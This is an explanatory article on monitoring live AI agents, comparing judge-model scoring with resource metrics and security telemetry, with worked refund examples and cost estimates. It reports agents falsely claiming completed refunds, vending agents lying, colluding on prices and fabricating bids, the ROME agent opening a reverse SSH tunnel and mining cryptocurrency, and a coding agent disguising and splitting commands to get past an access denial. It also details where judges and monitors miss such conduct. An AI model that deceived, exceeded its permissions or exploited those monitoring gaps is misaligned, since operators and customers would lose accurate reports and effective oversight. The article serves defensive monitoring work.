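# Scoring Live AI Agents with Judge Models as an Early Warning of Misbehavior

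## Agents in production and what a monitor can observe

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps and calls other software, known as tools, to look things up or change them. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and order stock, and somebody has to notice when the work goes wrong. Most operators monitor how fast the service responds, how many requests fail, what it costs and which computers it connects to. A smaller number also have a second language model read and score the agents' live work. The guide *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* cites a survey by LangChain, which makes software for building agents, in which 89% of respondents had some way of observing their agents and 37.3% evaluated live work.

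Live scoring is meant to warn of misbehavior sooner and more reliably than measurements of the underlying system do. Testing whether it does requires some terms, and an example of one small failure can introduce most of them.

### A refund that never happened

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card. The airline's database has no record of the refund. Advani calls it false success when an agent reports a task as done and it is not. The customer leaves satisfied and nobody at the airline has a reason to investigate, whereas after a crash or a refusal the customer would have known that something had gone wrong.

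A customer might ask an airline's agent for a refund on a changed flight. The agent makes a tool call by outputting the name of a reservation lookup tool and the booking number, and the airline's software executes the call and returns the booking. A second call fetches the fare rules. The agent tells the customer the refund amount, and the customer agrees. The agent should then call the refund tool, but it writes the closing message instead. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found this pattern repeatedly in OpenAI's GPT-5, which would commit to an action after the user confirmed it and then never make the call.

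A run is everything from the customer's request to the agent's last action. Its trace is the stored record of the messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's written reasoning where the operator can get it. The trace is separate from the outcome, which is what happened in the world. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a flight booking: an agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

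Operators do not get a full trace automatically. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, sets out a common format for agents' steps in *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The monitoring company Honeycomb lists typical fields, including the model, the tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for), the tool's name, the parameters and the result. The infrastructure vendor TrueFoundry points out that recording the content of messages is optional and sensitive. An operator who leaves it off will have token counts and timings for the refund run, but no closing message to compare with the tool calls.

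### What each monitor records

The oldest kind of monitoring tracks numbers. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, defines monitoring as collecting and displaying real-time quantities such as query counts, error counts and processing times. For agents, operators add token use, cost and the number of tool calls. These are all resource and API metrics (an API is the interface through which one program calls another). They measure how the system runs but don't record the content of its work. Security telemetry is the record of network, identity and host activity that security tools watch, such as logins, connections and the programs that start on a machine.

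A judge model is a language model that reads a trace and scores it against a rubric, a set of written criteria. The airline's rubric might require that every action the agent claims to have taken matches a successful tool call. Cao and colleagues use a similar criterion, which they call "execution consistency".

| Monitor | What it records | What it holds on the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Resource and API metrics | Latency, error rate, load, tokens, cost, tool-call counts | Normal latency, successful responses, normal cost |
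| Security telemetry | Network, identity and host activity | The agent's usual account, connecting to the usual systems |
| Judge model | A score for the trace against a rubric | A claimed refund with no refund call before it |
| Outcome check | The state of the airline's database | No refund for this booking |

The error rate stays flat because an API cannot return an error for a request it never received. The count of tool calls is one lower than it should be, but one missing call does not stand out because different requests need different numbers of calls. In the airline tasks that Cao and colleagues ran, three models averaged between 7.0 and 8.7 calls per task.

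In theory, service engineers count such failures as errors. *The Four Golden Signals*, a set of notes on Google's chapter, defines errors to include requests that fail outright and requests that fail implicitly, for instance by returning the wrong content. But counting implicit failures requires checking the content, and most counters rely on status codes.

So the evidence is in the trace, but a judge model may miss it, since Advani found that a confident closing message sways judges. Other versions of the failure can't be caught by reading the trace at all. Suppose the agent calls the refund tool, the tool returns "success", and the payment system then drops the transaction. The trace would show no fault, even though the customer never got the money. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading among the drawbacks of monitoring live systems. Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents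 run small businesses, met the same limit with real vending machines. It admits in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its oversight models often could not verify whether an agent was telling the truth.

In both versions, a few lines of code could check whether the refund is in the database. Anthropic advises using deterministic checks like this where possible, and language models where the grading needs more flexibility. A judge model is therefore worth its cost for failures for which nobody has written, or can write, such a check.

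### Worse work and misbehavior

A single "quality score" for an agent tends to blur two different problems, quality regressions and misbehavior. A quality regression is a fall in how well agents do their tasks, and it doesn't imply harmful conduct. Misbehavior is conduct outside what the user or operator allowed, such as cheating, false reports or unauthorised access. The refund run contains a false report, so it counts as misbehavior whatever the cause. Motive is a poor basis for the definition because Andon Labs found deception hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness, even with access to the agents' messages. A regression shows only across many runs, as a rising share of failures, so one failed refund is not a regression.

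Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in the spring of 2026 without misbehaving. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks, because some users faced very long waits. On March 26, it shipped a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn instead, so the agent progressively lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. On April 16, the company added an instruction to write briefly, which made the code worse. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests forbidden conduct.

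The resource metrics were mixed. Lower effort improved latency, but the bug made requests miss a cache that reduces the cost of repeated calls. Anthropic believes this is why some customers' usage allowances drained unexpectedly fast. Its own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company says user reports led it to the fixes. The traces did show signs of the change. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files, which found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first.

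The clearest case of misbehavior without a regression is a simulation. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business to run for a year. Inc. reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ended with about $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and that it colluded on prices and lied to customers about refunds. No model had done better on the benchmark. In one case recounted by Claude World, the model promised a customer $3.50 for an expired Snickers bar but never sent the money, reasoning that every dollar counts. An operator who told a real shop assistant to do whatever it took to maximise the balance would not expect the assistant to behave this way, although the model had been given that instruction and it arguably permitted lying.

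Later models have varied in their behavior. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still engaged in price-fixing, though less often, and showed none of the other deceptive or power-seeking conduct of its recent predecessors. Its business also did much worse, and it wired roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then set a record mean balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids.

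Agents can also misbehave while successfully completing more ordinary work. Cao and colleagues examined runs by three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, with GPT-5 as the judge. Depending on the model and domain, 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained at least one violation, such as a breach of policy or an invented detail. A judge that scored only task completion would be expected to pass all of these runs. An operator who wants warning of misbehavior therefore has to include conduct in the rubric and track it separately from task success.

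### Two jobs for a live score

Operators want live scores for two purposes. One is to track an average over many runs. Say the airline's agent handles 10,000 runs a day and 2% of them end in false success. If a new version of the model doubles that share, a random sample of several hundred runs a day should show the rise before long. The judge can be wrong about a fair number of runs. As long as its error rate stays steady, the rise will still show, though less clearly, because the errors affect scores from before and after the change alike.

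The other purpose is to find a single rare bad run, such as one in which an agent copies customer records to an outside address. That run shifts the day's average by a hundredth of a percentage point, too little to see on a chart. To catch it, the judge has to read that run and score it correctly. If the judge reads a random 2% sample of runs, the chance that the sample includes that run is 2%.

Monitoring methods also differ in timing. *Evaluating AI Agents in Production* separates guardrails, which are fast checks that can block an action before it takes effect, from online evaluations, which usually score a sample of runs after the response has gone out. An hour's delay hardly matters to a weekly average, but it can matter a great deal when an agent is already sending records outside the company. Andon Labs checked its vending agents' work in two passes. One group of oversight models read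 short, overlapping windows of messages in real time and reported obvious cases. A reasoning model periodically checked much longer stretches of the history for misconduct that a short window could not reveal.

### Earlier, and more often right

The case for live scoring depends on whether the score changes earlier than resource metrics and security telemetry do, and whether its alarms are more often correct than theirs. A monitor can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. For example, an overly sensitive monitor will raise alarms early, but they will be mostly false.

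Lead time is the time between a usable alarm and the harm it warns of, so it depends on what counts as the harm. If the harm is the false message to the airline's customer, a judge that scores finished runs is always too late. If the harm is the missing money, which the customer discovers on a card statement three weeks later, an alarm within the hour leaves almost three weeks to issue the refund. If the airline mainly fears that this will happen to a hundred customers, the first two or three cases serve as the warning. A signal that changes early enough to act on is called a leading indicator, and the same score can be a leading indicator of harm to a hundred customers even if it comes too late for the first.

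Describing how well a monitor identifies bad runs takes three numbers, which are easiest to read from a table of counts. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 runs are bad, and the monitor flags 575 runs.

| | Bad runs | Good runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| All runs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A monitor that scores 100 bad runs and 9,900 good ones might flag 80 of the bad runs and 495 of the good ones. Its recall, the share of bad runs it flags, is then 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of good runs it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are bad, is 80 of 575, or about 14%. About six in seven alarms are false because good runs far outnumber bad ones. If bad runs were ten times rarer and recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the monitor would catch 8 bad runs and raise about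 500 false alarms, so precision would fall below 2%.

A monitor whose alarms are "more often right" has higher precision, but precision alone favors monitors that rarely raise an alarm. A monitor that raised a single correct alarm all year would score 100%. Two monitors can be compared fairly by setting them to the same recall, or having them flag the same number of runs, and then checking what share of each one's alarms were correct.

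Both also have to be checked against the same list of bad runs. Packt's *Points to remember* defines precision in service engineering as the proportion of detected events that are significant. A latency alarm during a real slowdown counts as significant by that definition, but if no agent misbehaved during the slowdown, it is a false alarm for detecting misbehavior.

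## What resource, API and security metrics catch

Service engineers had a way to check whether a system works long before anyone ran AI agents on it. Google advises operators who can measure only four things about a service to choose latency, traffic, errors and saturation, which it calls the four golden signals. Latency is the time a request takes. Google's engineers track it separately for successful and failed requests, because a request that fails on a dropped database connection may return very quickly and make the average misleadingly low. Traffic is the demand on the service, such as requests per second. Errors are requests that fail, including any that break a commitment, such as responding within one second. Saturation is how full the service is, measured by the resource it will run out of first, such as memory.

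These metrics give early warning of capacity failures. Latency often rises before a service saturates, and the latency of the slowest 1% of requests, measured over one minute, can be a very early sign. Similarly, a forecast that a disk will fill in four hours gives an engineer time to act.

Google is more conservative about when to wake an engineer. It advises teams to put far more effort into catching symptoms, such as slow pages for users, than causes, such as an overloaded processor. A busy processor may harm nobody, and people who get too many alerts start to skim them. But alerting on symptoms gives teams less warning. Google concedes that testing a service from outside, as a user would, is "fairly useless" for problems that are imminent but have not begun.

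The advice also works poorly for misbehaving agents, since a customer who wrongly believes a refund is coming sees no symptom. One of Google's examples of a symptom is private content that anyone can read after a software update drops the access rules. Every request for that content succeeds at normal speed, so the four signals may not change. Google tells teams never to raise an alert merely because something looks a bit weird, but makes an exception for security audits of narrowly defined components. Much of the telemetry that catches misbehaving agents falls under that exception.

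### Signals specific to agents

An agent decides how many steps to take, so operators also count what happens inside each run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics* recommends recording each operation's token use when the count is readily available. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, the standard metrics cover token use and duration, while the conventions for agents and their tools are still changing. Bertram (2026), in *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, adds token totals for each agent, caps on steps and retries, budget alerts, and a circuit breaker for each tool, which cuts off calls if the tool keeps failing. Operators can also track the tool-error rate (the share of tool calls that return an error), repeated calls with the same parameters, and outbound connections.

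Token use grows much faster than the number of steps, because the model normally rereads the whole history of the run at every step. If a run starts with *c* tokens of instructions and each step adds *k* more, the model reads *nc* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens over *n* steps. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 added per step, a run of 8 steps reads 44,000 tokens, while a run of 80 steps reads 3.32 million, about 75 times as many. Token counts are therefore a sensitive way to detect runs that go on too long, unless the agent's software trims the history.

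Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* reports that 52 of the software firm's 3,808 archived sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used half of all the input tokens. All 52 ran in a setting called goal mode, and on average each used about 70 times as many input tokens as one of the other sessions. In goal mode the software restarts the model 0.03 seconds after every turn, so an agent waiting for a slow job checks on it repeatedly, rereading hundreds of thousands of tokens each time. Yet these sessions only doubled the overall average. Because an average can hide a few extreme cases, Google's engineers sort requests into bands by latency instead of relying on the mean.

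### Which failures move which signals

A crash is the easiest failure to see because the error rate rises and fewer runs finish, although average latency may fall if the failures are quick. But an agent that gets an error from a tool may try another approach and complete the run, in which case the tool-error rate rises while the error rate for whole runs stays flat.

When an agent is stuck in an endless loop, every call may succeed, so the error rate can stay at zero. The number of steps, tokens and repeated calls rises, but it also rises when an agent is waiting inefficiently, as the Codex sessions were, so these metrics cannot distinguish the two cases.

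An agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill when each call is expensive. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. A financial-services company was using an agent to reconcile its accounting ledger. The agent hit a corrupted null value, the tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions.

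That is more than $800 a minute. If the agent spent at a steady rate, a $1,000 ceiling would have stopped it in just over a minute, provided the software counted calls as they happened instead of waiting for the bill. For this kind of failure, a simple counter is better than a judge model because it can halt the run without anyone deciding what the agent was doing. Not every operator has such a ceiling. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, the head of Maxio, caught the waste while out at dinner.

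A wrong answer can take as long and cost as much as a right one. According to Google, only end-to-end tests can detect a service returning the wrong content with a success code. An agent's operator could run such a test by asking the live system a question with a known answer every few minutes. That would expose a fault that affects everybody, but probably not one that depends on a particular customer's booking. Traffic may also rise gradually as customers who get wrong answers ask again, but it can rise for many other reasons.

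If the agent falsely reports that it issued a refund, the customer has no reason to ask again, so the metrics won't show a repeat request. The airline could compare the number of refund API calls with the number of refunds its agent promised, but counting promises means reading the messages. Unless an operator trains a classifier on sequences of API calls, it has few ways to use the metrics to distinguish a failed refund from a conversation in which the customer decided against one.

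Security monitoring can record unauthorised access when it breaks a rule someone has written, for example through a refused login or a connection to an unfamiliar address. An agent that abuses access it already has may produce nothing unusual. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant persuaded a company's internal AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise. The testers gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a site for storing code. Because the company had approved GitHub as a destination, the assistant could copy sensitive internal code and push it to the testers' account. An alert on unapproved domains would not have caught this, but a rule about which GitHub accounts may receive code might have.

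Misuse of computing power usually means cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by performing calculations. Mining raises processor load and cost, and it normally needs an outside network connection. Akamai, a network security company, explains that a miner using a mining proxy must first log in through Stratum, a protocol for handing out the work. If a firewall recognises this traffic, that is much better evidence of mining than high processor load, which is normal on busy machines.

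| Failure | Signals that should move | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Error rate, number of finished runs | The agent works around a failed tool |
| Endless loop | Steps, repeated calls, tokens | Legitimate waiting looks the same |
| Runaway spend | Spend and calls per minute | Billing data that arrives late |
| Wrong answer | None reliably; end-to-end tests catch some cases | A success code and normal cost |
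| False report | None reliably | A satisfied customer and normal cost |
| Unauthorised access | Refused requests, new destinations, volume of outgoing data | Permissions the agent already holds |
| Misuse of computing power | Outbound connections, processor load, cost | Disguised traffic, machines that are already busy |

Metrics can be very good at catching what an agent does to a computer or a network, as in the case of ROME. They are weakest when the fault is in what the agent wrote.

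### The ROME case

ROME is a coding agent built by a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes training it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software reinforces whatever scores well. ROME worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to contain its actions. The sandbox system restricted each sandbox's network access and could report its resource use. The agent's own software could detect loops and failed tool calls.

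The first sign of trouble came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, not from any of these. Early one morning, it flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the training servers, and the team held an urgent meeting. Some alerts were for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team treated it as an ordinary security incident, perhaps caused by a badly configured filter on outgoing traffic or an outside intruder.

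But the violations kept recurring, with no clear pattern in their timing. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model's logs showed the agent initiating the steps that led to the traffic.

In one instance, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. SSH is a standard way to control one computer from another. Normally the outside computer starts the connection, and a firewall can block it. With a reverse tunnel, the inside computer starts the connection and the outside one can send commands back through it, so a filter on incoming connections doesn't block it. The agent had also diverted graphics processors from training to cryptocurrency mining, which raised the team's costs. Neither action was requested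 in the task prompts or needed for the tasks. The team regards both as side effects of reinforcement learning.

All of this happened in training, not in production. The servers behind the alerts were training servers, and heise's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* also places the behavior in training. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports instead that the behavior did not appear in the training stage. This may be a misreading of the team's remark that its first signal did not come from "training curves", the charts of a model's progress.

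Processor load probably would not have exposed the mining quickly. The team reports that demand for graphics processors peaks after each model update and then falls while a few slow runs finish. These swings would make mining much harder to notice on a load chart.

ROME is strong evidence that security telemetry can catch serious misbehavior that nobody was looking for. It is weaker evidence about whether telemetry beats live scoring, because the team describes no judge model reading these runs for misconduct. The team did use a language model to filter training data, but that model checked whether successful runs addressed the problem they were given. The team eventually found evidence of the misbehavior in the traces, so a judge with a suitable rubric might have flagged the same runs as early as the firewall did. The report gives no duration for the mining or the tunnel, so the firewall's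 lead time is unknown. Some of the harm had evidently begun before the alarm, since the firewall reacted to traffic the agent had already sent.

Afterwards the team sorted the unsafe behavior in its logs into categories and built training tasks with hidden hazards, along with examples of how to complete them safely. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model.

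### Independent records, missing explanations

The firewall's records were useful partly because the agent did not write them. The agent's own words make up most of the trace a judge model reads, and they can sway its score. What an agent writes to a customer does not change a count of its connections, as long as the agent cannot tamper with the log. Counting also takes little enough compute to cover every run, whereas a judge model has to read each trace it scores. It doesn't require the operator to keep customers' messages, either.

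Metrics that cover all activity can still be inaccurate, and even accurate ones don't identify the cause of a problem. Codex users ran into both limitations in June 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex额度异常消耗致48小时内两次重置，OpenAI修复并发放重置卡* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. On June 25, developers noticed that a single message could use up their entire allowance. Two days later, the product's head suggested that a safeguard against abuse might be mislabeling users. On June 30, OpenAI reported several overlapping faults. Automatic code reviews ran too often, tasks split into unnecessary subtasks, and failed jobs kept retrying in the background. The usage meter also recorded review traffic under other models and counted requests that had never finished.

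Stolen credentials can also cause a jump in spending. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that thieves using them have run up more than $100,000 in a day on some companies' accounts. On a spending chart, this would look much like the accounting agent's loop, but the operator has to revoke credentials rather than stop an agent.

Records of who did what can mislead in the same way. In another case Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant and spread a self-copying program through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Account records alone could have made the developer look responsible. Mandiant wants security teams to rely more on real-time telemetry about behavior.

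ROME's developers could explain their alarm because they had kept the traces and matched them to the firewall's log by time. With the log alone, they would have known which servers the traffic came from, but they might have kept looking for an intruder.

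## How live agent runs are scored

A judge model depends on the stored trace even more than ROME's developers did, because its only information about a run is the text that other software passes to it. That text goes through several stages between the agent and the judge, and a fault at any stage can lead the judge to give a confident score for something the agent never did.

### From the agent to the judge

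The operator must first turn on recording of messages and tool results, which is off by default under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. If volume or privacy is a concern, the standard recommends storing the content separately and keeping a reference to it in the trace. Operators may also shorten long messages, but an airline that trims tool results to save space may cut the line where the refund tool reported an error.

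The operator then has to remove private data. OpenTelemetry's format allows a hook, which is the operator's own code that can alter messages before they are stored. An airline would want to remove names and card numbers. But if its code replaces every number with the same marker, the judge can't check whether the refund the agent promised matches the amount in the refund call. The code can avoid this by giving each booking number its own marker and leaving amounts unchanged. Private data also has to be removed before the judge reads the text. Grafana's *Configure evaluators and evaluation rules*, a guide to a monitoring product, notes that the product's judges send the content to an outside model provider.

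The operator also chooses how much of the work to score at once. Grafana's users can trigger a judge after every model call, after each reply to the customer, or once a conversation has been idle for a set time. Scoring single steps gives the earliest result. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing judges, uses this approach and shows the judge only what the agent had available at that step, as in live use. However, a judge that reads only the latest exchange might wrongly flag an agent for confirming a refund it issued two messages earlier. A judge that reads the whole conversation avoids that mistake but has to wait until the customer stops replying.

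Filters can exclude harmful runs from scoring. Databricks, a data-software company, gives an example in its guide *Set up production monitoring* in which a safety judge scores every run that finished with the status "OK". If an agent deleted customer records and then crashed, the judge would not score that run.

Fixed checks take little enough compute to run on everything, and they can beat a judge where someone has written a clear rule. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on more than 2,000 traces from five models. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had the full transcript and the grading rules' source code but missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules caught. With the server logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The comparison favors rules, since it counts only violations that the rule-based system had found. Still, a model given a rule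 may fail to apply it, whereas code applies it every time.

Operators can also use a fixed check to decide which runs the judge reads. The airline might send the judge only the runs in which the agent wrote "refund". That would save money, but the judge wouldn't read a run in which the agent instead wrote "I've put the money back on your card".

In the last stage before the judge, called rendering, software turns the structured record into plain text. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines a renderer that copied the text of messages but omitted the separate field holding tool calls. Agents often leave the message text empty when they call a tool, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank. The files still matched their recorded hashes, digital fingerprints that show only whether a file has changed.

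The judges did not reliably reveal the fault either. One setup, using Claude Opus 5, abstained at least once on every blank step. The other four often flagged blank steps as errors, including 7 to 22 of the 27 where the agent had acted correctly. After the researchers restored the tool calls, the Opus 5 setup flagged 20 of 30 faulty steps, up from 2. The results cover 30 runs of a single pipeline, chosen because the researchers already knew about the fault, so they cannot show how common such faults are. The researchers propose a test that other operators can easily copy, which is to feed the renderer a step with no text and one tool call and check that the call appears in the output.

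Some products leave out evidence by design. Grafana's default transcript for a new judge lists the tool calls without their results. If the refund tool returned an error and the agent claimed success anyway, the judge would see only a refund call and a claim that it succeeded. A more detailed setting includes the results, but either transcript holds at most 32,000 bytes, or roughly 8,000 tokens of English. Grafana shortens longer transcripts, starting with the middle of the agent's earlier messages, and marks each cut.

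### A rubric for the refund run

A short rubric for the airline might ask the judge to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to five questions, and to quote its evidence from the trace:

1. Did the agent tell the customer that it had issued a refund?
2. If so, does a call to the refund tool for this booking come before that message?
3. If there was a call, did the tool's result report success?
4. If there was a call, does its amount match the amount the agent gave the customer?
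5. Did the agent do or claim anything else that the customer had not agreed to or that the airline's policy forbids?

The refund run gets a "yes" on the first line and a "no" on the second, which is enough to flag it. The fifth line is there to catch new failures, which a rubric of only known ones would miss, but it is the hardest to answer consistently. Lines 2 to 4 are mostly lookups, so the airline could have the judge find the claim and let ordinary code do the matching.

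A general score from 1 to 10 would be harder to interpret. The agent on the refund run was polite, found the right booking and quoted the right fare rules. One judge might give it 8 for good service and another 2 for the missing refund. In Grafana's product, new numeric scores run from 1 to 10 by default and pass at 7, so a run scored 8 would pass. An engineer who disagreed with the 8 would have no particular statement to check. With the rubric, the engineer can look for a refund call and see within seconds whether the judge was right. Code can also confirm that each quotation appears in the trace.

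Some evidence suggests that specific criteria make judges more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had models grade answers to open biomedical questions. Replacing free-form scores with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82, though the judges could agree and all be wrong. The checklist also allowed "partial" as an answer, so its criteria were not strictly yes-or-no. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting graded ratings into yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters.

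The numeric scale also matters. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 people and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, the models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale. The study didn't include yes-or-no questions or agent traces, so it is evidence against a 0–10 scale but doesn't show that a checklist is better.

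Separate criteria also make a judge's mistakes easier to locate. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), 5 of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of a judge's 85 errors. An operator who found such a pattern could rewrite those lines. However, yes-or-no answers don't measure severity. A $5 discrepancy and a $5,000 one both get a "no" on line 4, so the airline would need a separate severity rating to decide which alarm to read first.

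### From answers to an alert

Software attaches the judge's result to the stored trace. Databricks tells users to allow 15 to 20 minutes for initial processing after they schedule a judge. Some runs will have no result because the judge timed out or ran out of tokens. Grafana's judges stop when a customer uses up its monthly allowance, although the fixed checks continue. A dashboard that shows only the average of the latest scores could then look healthy for the last week of the month even though no runs are being judged. The airline should therefore count unscored runs and "cannot tell" answers separately, and not treat either as a pass.

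The simplest alert compares an average with a threshold. Databricks' *How to monitor the quality of your agent on production traffic*, a guide to an older product, gives an example alert that fires when the share of passing runs falls below 80%. If the airline's only failures were false successes and they doubled from 2% to 4% of runs, the pass rate would fall from 98% to 96% and the alert would not fire. The example also excludes runs without a "yes" or "no" from the average. For individual bad runs, Grafana lets operators send any conversation with a given score to a collection for people to review.

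### Checking an action before it runs

A model can also check an agent's actions before they take effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check in the company's coding agent. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For each remaining action, a model first gives a "yes" or "no" answer on whether to block it, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. It reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. If it still flags an action after that, the system blocks the action, and the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system calls in a person or ends the session.

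Adding the second stage greatly reduces wrongful blocks but makes the check miss more unauthorised actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. At the 0.4% rate, an agent that took 50 harmless actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent.

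Anthropic's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's prose from influencing the model's decision, and keeps out hostile instructions hidden in web pages. It also means the check could not catch the false refund claim, because the agent took no action that the model could block and made the claim in prose that the model doesn't receive. An airline could address this by treating the closing message as an action and holding it until a judge had compared it with the tool calls, though the customer would wait a little longer for a reply.

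Checking destructive commands before they run has a clear advantage over scoring them afterward. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how such a check stopped an agent inside the company from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). Together with other deletions the agent had queued, this would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. A score half an hour later would have come too late to prevent the damage. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most developers.

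| | Check before the action | Score after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The agent waits at each check | The agent never waits, but the alarm comes later |
| Cost | Grows with the number of actions checked | One reading per run |
| Evidence | The run so far | The whole run, including what happened next |
| Harm it can prevent | The action itself | Lasting effects and repeats |

### A daily judge bill

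Suppose the airline scores all 10,000 of its daily runs. The finished trace is 10,000 tokens long for the 8-step run in the earlier token example and 82,000 for the 80-step run, and a judge needs to read it only once. The rubric and instructions might add 1,000 tokens, and the judge might write 100 tokens for each of the five lines. Prices vary between models, so this example uses $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

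The judge then reads 110 million tokens a day for $110 and writes 5 million for $25. The total is $135 a day, or about 1.4 cents a run. Longer runs and more frequent scoring raise the bill quickly:

| Method | Daily bill, 8-step runs | Daily bill, 80-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| One call for the finished run | $135 | $855 |
| A separate call for each rubric line | $575 | $4,175 |
| A short check after every step | $640 | $35,200 |

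*MyPCBench* (2026) uses separate calls, with an average of 6.5 rubric lines per task. Checking every step is expensive on long runs because the judge, like the agent, rereads a growing history. Discounts for cached text would reduce the costs in the last two rows, and Anthropic saves more by exempting harmless actions. Truncating runs to Grafana's limit of about 8,000 tokens would also save money. One call per 80-step run would cost about $115 a day instead of $855, but the judge would see only a tenth of each run.

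Staff time may cost more than running the judge. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 575 runs flagged in a day in the earlier example would need about 48 hours to read them all.

### OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a judge that OpenAI has used on its own employees' coding agents. The judge, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their outputs. It covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the exceptions are custom or local setups. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigns a category and a severity level and sends suspicious cases to people. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make the judge more useful for security and could eventually allow it to check actions before the agent takes them.

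Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, or about seven a day, few enough for people to investigate each one. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system, so ordinary work produced fewer. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming.

One alert involved an agent that received an "Access is denied" error. It tried several ways around the restriction, disguising suspicious content and splitting the work into smaller steps so that no single step looked wrong, before eventually switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged these workarounds, and rewriting the instructions made similar incidents less frequent. The monitor could read the whole sequence of commands, while an error counter would probably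 have shown little more than a refused request, which is common in coding work.

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that people would probably have missed. This is good evidence that the monitor adds to what employees report, but it does not measure recall. Employees are likely to notice and report the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest for a judge model to catch. If 1,000 runs were bad, employees reported the 20 most obvious, and the monitor flagged those 20 and 280 of the other bad runs, its recall would be 30% even though it caught everything that employees reported.

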